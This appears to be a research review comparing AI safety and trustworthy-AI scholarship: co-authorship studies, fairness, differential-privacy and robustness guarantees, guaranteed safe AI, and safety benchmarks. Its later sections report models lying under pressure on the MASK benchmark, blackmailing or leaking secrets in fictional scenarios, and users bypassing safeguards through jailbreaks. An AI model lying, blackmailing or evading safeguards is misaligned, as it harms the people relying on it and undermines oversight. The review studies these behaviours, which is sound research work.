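Many of the papers measured trust instead of trustworthiness, by asking people how much they trusted a system or watching whether they followed its advice. A nurse may follow the advice of a triage model that misses heart attacks, so such results reveal little about whether the model deserves trust. Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt at verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers. The rest most often used surveys.

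These findings are limited because the review would have missed any paper that tested a system's safety without using the word "trustworthiness". But the review does show that ethics conferences are an imperfect stand-in for trustworthy AI research. Only about one in seven of the roughly 1,800 papers they have published since 2018 uses that word, and much of the work on adversarial attacks and privacy that Toney and Probasco found appears elsewhere.

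### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a trial with papers they had labelled by hand, the search returned too many irrelevant ones, so they had a language model check every match, which left 6,442 papers.

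Roytburg and Miller then labelled each paper by its keywords. A paper with only safety terms counted as safety, one with only ethics terms counted as ethics, and one with both counted as mixed. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labelled authors in the same way, from all their papers together. These labels differ from those in the other counts:

| Topic | 2026 conference classification | ETO | Roytburg and Miller |
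|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Adversarial robustness | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Explainability | Separate class | Safety | Safety |
| Bias and fairness | Separate class | Safety, if the work is practical | Ethics |
| Privacy | No class of its own | Mostly left out | Ethics |

Because "trustworthy AI" is one of the ethics terms, a paper on robustness that describes its subject as trustworthy AI would count as mixed, whatever its authors think about ethics.

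To study collaboration, Roytburg and Miller took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together. They report that 83.1 per cent of links joined authors from the same field, far more than the roughly half expected if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety authors alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

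However, the 83.1 per cent figure is of little use for understanding researchers who work in both fields. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link joined two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, and mixed authors were not counted as a separate group. Yet Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of the authors in this network as mixed. They must either have left these people's links out of the calculation or assigned the people to one side. More of the researchers who publish repeatedly have used terms from both lists than from only one.

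Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of these chains. (In their abstract, they attribute the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their table ranks authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and repeated the calculation, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

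The divide between the fields also looks less dramatic when measured by the distance between authors. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors were that close, so ethics authors were slightly less connected to each other than to safety authors. Within seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

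Conferences may produce some of the separation. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of the papers, while safety has no comparable conference, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, which safety researchers use heavily. Co-authorship also doesn't measure all influence, since a safety researcher may adopt a method from a fairness paper and cite it without ever writing with its authors. Roytburg and Miller acknowledged this, but chose co-authorship because it is direct evidence of collaboration, whereas people cite papers for many reasons.

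### What the two fields write about each other

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined the papers' contents in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Their ethics sample was 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT. Their safety sample was 1,780 papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it integrated ideas from both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated a score below 3 as low, which gave four groups:

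- Disengagement (95.4 per cent of papers): low on both scales.
- Compartmentalised coexistence (72 papers): ideas from both fields, with little discussion of the other field's positions.
- Critical bridging (59 papers): high on both scales.
- Radical confrontation (32 papers): direct engagement with the other field, mostly to reject its views.

"Disengagement" sounds more hostile than the measurement justifies, because the score cannot detect the deliberate refusal to engage that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. A paper on a faster way to calculate a measure of fairness would get this label if it never mentioned alignment, even if it had no reason to. The label also covers papers that cite the other field briefly. In all, 60 per cent of safety papers and 75 per cent of ethics papers never refer to the other field, which is a plainer measure of the distance between them.

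The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not fully independent evidence. Roytburg and Miller got agreement above 0.9 when they checked their own language model, but its task was easier because it only had to decide whether a paper belonged in the sample.

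Disengagement would probably still be by far the biggest group even if the scores contained large errors. Comparisons among the smaller groups are more sensitive to errors. For example, 1.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.3 per cent of safety papers fell under radical confrontation. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on 26 ethics papers and six safety papers.

Papers that bridge the two fields are often about human values. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper applies a safety method to an ethical question. For example, it might take the method of training a model on a reward that represents human preferences and ask whose preferences should count.

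None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness and resistance to attack, compared with 20 per cent of the disengaged papers, although robustness belongs to both fields. A researcher can make a classifier harder to fool without discussing how the two fields relate, and both fields can use the result. The absence of robustness from the bridging papers is therefore evidence about how people write, and does not show that the technical work is useful to only one field.

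The overlap is much greater when the papers are compared by research problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies in each field, and one of them sorted all the papers by title and abstract. Both fields worked on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use and changes in data after training, but their aims often differed. When data change, safety researchers tend to look for a drop in performance, while ethics researchers look for a loss of fairness. With open-weight models, safety researchers concentrate on misuse, and ethics researchers on liability and accountability. Nobody independently checked the sorting, so the exact extent of the overlap is uncertain.

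### Does each field distract from the other?

Critics of AI safety argue that it diverts talent, money and attention from harms that are already happening, many of them to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The critics object that fairness has to wait until researchers have dealt with extreme risks that may never materialise. Some of the confrontational ethics papers add that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. One of the papers cited for this second objection dates from 2022. The objection gets weaker as systems become more capable, but the claim about diverted resources does not depend on it.

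The complaint in the other direction is that ethics research is hard to act on. Engineers may agree that a system should be just and inclusive and still not know what to change in the model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. A cruder version, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard as an oversimplification, is that ethics researchers deny what AI can do and work on problems that do not matter to humanity's long-term future.

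Roytburg and Miller reply that the fields need each other, because a safe system must be just, and a just system must be robust and controllable. That is a reasonable goal, but it does not answer the distraction argument, since two useful kinds of research can still compete for the same grant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest treating biased algorithms and loss of control as points on one continuum, in which people lose power over decisions that affect them. They also recommend work on shared problems, such as determining what an evaluation can establish, because solving these would help both fields. They do not think the fields should merge, and accept that separate research can preserve useful differences.

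Whether safety research takes resources from ethics research depends on how the money and researchers' time would otherwise have been used. In the 2026 conference classification, 120 safety papers credited the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and only ten credited the next philanthropic funder. If that money would never have gone to fairness research, fairness research lost nothing directly. However, most of the recent safety papers had no known link to a safety funder or organisation. The people who wrote them might otherwise have studied fairness or worked on making AI more capable. Counting papers cannot settle this, but examining grant records and researchers' earlier work might.

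## What mathematical guarantees cover and leave out

Most of the research in these counts relies on experiments, but some includes proofs. Unlike a test, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought of. Trustworthy AI researchers have proved results about fairness, privacy and robustness, and some safety researchers hope to prove that an advanced AI system will not cause serious harm.

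### Fairness and base rates

COMPAS is a program that scores American defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true and that one largely explained the other.

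Her result connects four quantities. For a hospital model that flags urgent patients, they are:

- the base rate, *p*: the share of a group's patients who really are urgent
- the positive predictive value, or precision (PPV): the share of flagged patients who are urgent
- the false-negative rate, or miss rate (FNR): the share of urgent patients the model fails to flag
- the false-positive rate (FPR): the share of non-urgent patients it flags

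FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting. The urgent patients whom the model flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms, as a share of the group, by the share of patients who are not urgent, 1 − *p*, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 500 urgent cases in the first and 200 in the second. The model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both. In the first group it flags 400 urgent patients and 100 non-urgent ones, so its false-positive rate is 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent. In the second it flags 160 urgent patients and 40 non-urgent ones, so its false-positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent. No redesign can make precision, miss rate and false-positive rate all equal across the two groups while the proportion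 of urgent cases differs, unless the model never flags a non-urgent patient.

In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which pushes the ratio higher.

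The formula holds however the model works, but it takes the base rates as given. If the police are more likely to catch one group, the recorded rate of reoffending will differ from the true one. The formula also does not determine which measure should be equal. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives longer sentences to defendants rated high-risk. If the policy adds a year and the false-positive rates are 20 and 5 per cent, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve about 55 days more on average than such people in the second. In the hospital, a false alarm means a patient sees a doctor sooner than necessary, so the same gap has quite different consequences.

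### What a privacy budget permits

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide any one person's record, has an exact definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which developers normally keep far below one divided by the number of records.

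Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain patient's record was in the hospital's training data. It then studies the finished model. With δ at zero, the definition limits how confident the insurer can become:

| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 times | 88.1% |
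| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | Over 99.9999% |

At ε = 0.1 the insurer learns almost nothing, at ε = 1 it may learn a fair amount, and by ε = 8 the guarantee rules out very little. These are worst cases, so a real attacker may learn much less.

At each step, DP-SGD, the usual training method, limits how far any single example can move the model's weights, then adds the noise. The guarantee assumes the developers implemented this correctly and chose a sensible unit to protect. If the unit is one hospital visit, a patient with ten visits has weaker protection, because the bound for ten records together is roughly ten times ε. The guarantee also does not protect the original records from theft.

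NIST describes differential privacy as fairly mature, with users that include the US Census Bureau, but warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Differential privacy permits some leakage at any ε above zero, so it would not support a vendor's claim that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database. NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations judge such claims.

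### A certified radius

An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Many defences have worked until somebody tried a stronger attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee that holds against every change to the picture up to a certain size.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a more stable one. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the strength of the noise, *p*A the probability of the most common answer and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the picture smaller than

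R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, these positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, where a change of 1 is the full range of brightness. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 steps of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by about five steps each.

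The method works because the noise is much larger than the attack, so a small change to the picture hardly alters the mix of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of such a change on the worst classifier that fits the two probabilities. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier. In practice the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set.

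On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the smoothed classifier was both correct and certified for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12 per cent at a radius of 3. The larger radius needed more noise, which reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 per cent.

A certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. For example, a model that recognises serious skin lesions by their surgical scars could receive a certificate for each of its mistakes. The certificate also does not cover changes outside the radius. These can include a slight rotation of a picture, which may change thousands of pixels by a large amount. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), other researchers have certified regions of different shapes, and some have proved limits on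 what smoothing can achieve.

### Conflicts between properties

The noise that differential privacy adds to hide a person's record also hides the record's unusual details. This makes it harder for a model to learn about a group with few records, because those details are most of what it has to learn from. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model with DP-SGD to recognise gender from photographs. The model was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was bigger than in a model trained without differential privacy.

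*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which private training reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an under-represented one. But in two other data sets, including one in which women were under-represented, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. The loss also depends on how complex each group's data are and on the method of protection. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of such conflicts, describes experiments in which PATE produced smaller differences between groups than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. In PATE, many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the answers used to train a final model.

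The people who get less accurate results may also get less privacy. DP-SGD gives everyone the same worst-case guarantee, but some records have less influence on the model and so leak less. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculates a separate ε for each record. In a dataset of face photographs, the average ε was 35 per cent higher for the racial group with the least accurate gender predictions than for the group with the most accurate predictions.

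Robustness can conflict with privacy and fairness. In a tutorial on trustworthy AI, Tang, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to resist attacks can make it easier to find out whose records were in the training data. Such training can also make accuracy less equal between groups, even when the data are balanced. But some properties support each other. For example, robust models tend to produce clearer maps of which parts of a picture influenced their answer.

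Some of these conflicts are firmer than others. The fairness formula shows that no model can have a certain combination of properties. The experiments measure only the trade-offs of particular methods, and a better method might reduce them.

### Guarantees for language models

Of the three guarantees, differential privacy is the easiest to apply to language models, because its definition does not depend on the kind of model being trained. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Private fine-tuning alone would have protected only the fine-tuning data, and the model might already have memorised personal details from its original training text. Such memorisation matters more in an open-weight model like VaultGemma, because anyone can probe the weights.

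The team gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without privacy had memorised some. This is evidence that the method works in practice, although the proof covers far more attacks than one test can.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, though most appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as separate. For seven copies together, the general rule gives an ε of 14, which allows a probability to change by a factor of more than a million. A fact about someone gets little protection if it appears on many web pages.

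Training with privacy also made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for a Gemma model of the same size trained without privacy. The team judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training also leads models to make more false statements. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on subjects too recent for its original training data. They had it write articles from the titles and used another model to check each claim against the real article. On AI topics, the average share of supported claims was 37.7 per cent without privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε =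 8. On science topics, the shares were 56.1, 53.6 and 53.5 per cent. The private models filled gaps in what they had learned with errors, rather than simply leaving that information out.

Most of these differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 on AI topics was not statistically significant. The automatic checker also often disagreed with people, although people too found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. The increase in unsupported claims is still notable because ε = 8 and ε = 16 are such weak guarantees in theory. A hospital that wanted a discharge summary generator with a small ε might have to accept more invented facts about its patients.

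Certified robustness is harder to apply to text than to images because it needs a measure of how small a change is. A tiny change to a picture's pixels normally leaves its subject the same, but adding "not" to a medical instruction can reverse its meaning, and a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. A certificate might cover a fixed list of changes, such as a few misspelt words, but attackers can use others. The fairness formula applies to any yes-or-no decision a language model makes. For longer answers, somebody first has to define what counts as a false positive.

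### When nobody can write the property down

Each of the three results concerns a property that is already defined, but much of alignment deals with goals that nobody can yet write down or check.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful, requires a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. A simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, would be open to reward hacking.

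Precise definitions can also lead to results that are less useful than they sound. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. They prove the three are incompatible. Their proof does not cover systems that make rare mistakes or are worse than people at a few tasks, and most people would accept either under a looser idea of safety.

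*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for any sound verifier that works by mechanical proof, some cases contain more information than the verifier can handle. Faster computers would not remove this limit, but engineers can still verify many useful properties of particular systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues think researchers can write down much more than they have so far. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

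For a more capable successor to the hospital's AI, the world model might predict what would happen to patients under each allocation of beds. The specification might require that the chance of leaving a heart attack untreated for ten minutes stays below one in 100,000. The verifier could check each proposed allocation even if nobody understood how the AI produced it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss serious faults. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The 17 researchers include Wing, who had helped to define trustworthy AI three years earlier.

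The main objection is that someone must also trust the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the approach only shifts the problem to the world model, because its supporters still have to show that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather they studied the threats directly. He also thought that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, was far too large for verification tools to analyse usefully.

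Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the Mars rover Perseverance. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or that its computer would keep running if a transistor was faulty. Dickson thought that predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body for years. As of 2022, the leading cell simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

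A world model, which an AI system uses to predict the results of its actions, may be unsafe to rely on even if it predicts well. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works on such models. Errors can enter through observations, memory or the way a system evaluates its plans, and later updates can preserve them. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a model performs in the rare situations where such an error would be dangerous.

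Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies, one of which is that the proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *q* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This helps only if *q* is tiny and somebody can estimate it. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 37 per cent if *q* is one in 1,000, and 99.9 per cent if *q* is one in a million.

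They also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world were predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and people may trust the word "guaranteed" too much.

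Mathematical guarantees are more convincing for narrow properties. One reader of Dickson's article objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and that proving this does not require simulating a human body. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs that an AI agent can act only within approved systems, or that it cannot send out more data than allowed. Such limits could reduce the damage from a system with unintended goals even if nobody could specify the right goals. Tegmark and colleagues also describe extracting an algorithm that a model has learned and rewriting it as verified code. This would work better for knowledge that people can state exactly, such as how to steer a rocket, than for the ability to recognise a face.

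The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and described on its page *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical settings, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research because it expected general AI models to gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then turned to tools for verifying software and hardware, with a firewall for power grids and other infrastructure as a possible first demonstration.

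In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA did not give the critics' objections as a reason for the change, but the new focus is close to the work that Hatfield-Dodds supported. Software is easier to verify than a hospital because it already follows exact rules. Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. ARIA is therefore also funding research on how people who disagree about acceptable risks could agree on a specification.

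## Experiments where trustworthiness and alignment research meet

When people cannot write down the property they want, they have to judge a model by its behaviour. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, and some help to show whether improving a trustworthy property, such as robustness or truthfulness, also improves safety.

### Testing the safety tests

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models, measure anything other than general ability. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics for 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have had no training as assistants. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most across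 models. This score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. A small Qwen model scored −7.56 and Llama-3 70B scored 4.58.

They then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to tell apart from one more test of capability. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. In these results, a higher benchmark score always means safer:

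| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions, used in oversight research | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting attempts by people to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
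| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and a benchmark's subject was a poor predictor of whether it did. BBQ, for example, uses questions that invite a stereotype. Its correlation with capability is −0.37 when the text leaves the answer open, but 0.77 when the text supplies the answer, because the question then tests reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the second version as a measure of safety.

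Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its record, shows how a formula can mix the two things. If *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is the share of its answers that are right at that confidence, a common measure called the Brier score is

average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

A lower Brier score is better. Its first term is the calibration error, and its second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always assigns 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0.24. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always assigns 85 per cent confidence is worse calibrated, yet its score is 0.06. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the calibration error alone.

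### What a correlation can support

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capabilities weakens the claim that a higher score reflects separate safety progress, because the developer could have got the same gain by training a bigger model. If a company releases a model that is better at everything and advertises its TruthfulQA score, the score is no evidence that the company did any safety work. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to describe presenting such gains as safety progress. The gains may still be useful, since a hospital is better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions. But they would probably have come anyway, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that persist as models grow.

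Researchers can avoid the difficulty by comparing the same model with and without a new technique. Ren and colleagues recognised this but did not trust it as a general rule. Early researchers on image robustness used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

A low correlation proves much less, because a benchmark that scored models at random would have one too. A strongly negative correlation can also result from a benchmark's design. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons and then reverses the score, so a model that knows more biology will nearly always do worse.

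Some of the high correlations reflect the choice of test more than the field. Researchers use GPQA in scalable oversight experiments because non-experts cannot easily check the answers, and these experiments measure whether a weaker judge can reach the right verdict with help. The correlation for GPQA shows only that capable models do well on a hard exam. Ren and colleagues concluded that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning safety research. That conclusion goes well beyond what correlations with exam scores can establish.

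A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the team's online summary, also objected that the correlations describe past models, and that newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training. If developers began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would turn positive even though the benchmark had not changed. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. Team member adamk agreed that the figures show no intrinsic or causal connection, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which problems will remain.

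### Later studies of capability and safety

More recent studies also find that more capable models are not necessarily safer, though they disagree about how capability and safety are related. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. It uses this rating as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of the leaderboard as a measure of alignment. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 and 0.11 points respectively.

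Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful check in *Safety, or Just Capability?* because their own results changed as they added models. They compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with how often the models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding 19 models shrank the correlation to −0.16, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original figure. An apparent conflict between two safety benchmarks disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18, with the correlation moving from −0.64 to 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative. The correlations of around 0.3 among the 26 chat models in "Safetywashing" could also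 be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues found that a program could do well on one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, by always answering "unsafe". In R-Judge, a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower.

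A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B got the best score in a comparison of 18 models, although it was one of the weaker ones. It recognised only 4 per cent of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless.

### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier "Safetywashing", tests a model's honesty separately from its knowledge. The researchers first put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for someone with something to hide. They then ask it about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what it "believes". The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answers, whether or not those answers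 are true.

No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60).

The second figure is less alarming than it looks. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie, including those where it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. A weak model that knows little therefore has fewer chances to lie. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a base model that did well on MASK because it seldom answered coherently. *DeepSight* (2026) found the opposite trend among open models. Those with more than 30 billion parameters averaged 0.47 on MASK, compared with 0.40 for smaller ones, and they led by wider margins on two other honesty tests. MASK is good evidence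 that accuracy and honesty are different properties, but it is still uncertain whether honesty falls as models grow.

### Robustness from images to language

Research on adversarial robustness began largely with image classifiers, and many safety researchers now use its methods on language models. *Safetywashing* reports how classifiers' scores on two kinds of robustness test correlate with their ordinary accuracy. For accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, the correlation was 0.98. For accuracy on images with small pixel changes calculated to fool each model, it was −0.42 across 63 models specially trained to resist such attacks.

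Language models showed a similar split. Scores on ANLI, a set of sentences that people wrote to trick older models, had a 0.82 correlation with capability. AdvGLUE adds misspellings and misleading rewording to ordinary language exercises. Its correlation was 0.66, about the same as the 0.62 for the unaltered exercises, so the alterations did not make it a separate test. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, correlated negatively with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43 depending on the kind of attack.

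Larger models have therefore mostly overcome the older collections of difficult examples, but not the attacks aimed at their safeguards. This may be changing. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks among 21 models, and 0.34 after they expanded the group to 41. Perhaps developers now give more safety training to their most capable models, as the reader of "The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research" had supposed. The difference between the two correlations may also be due to chance.

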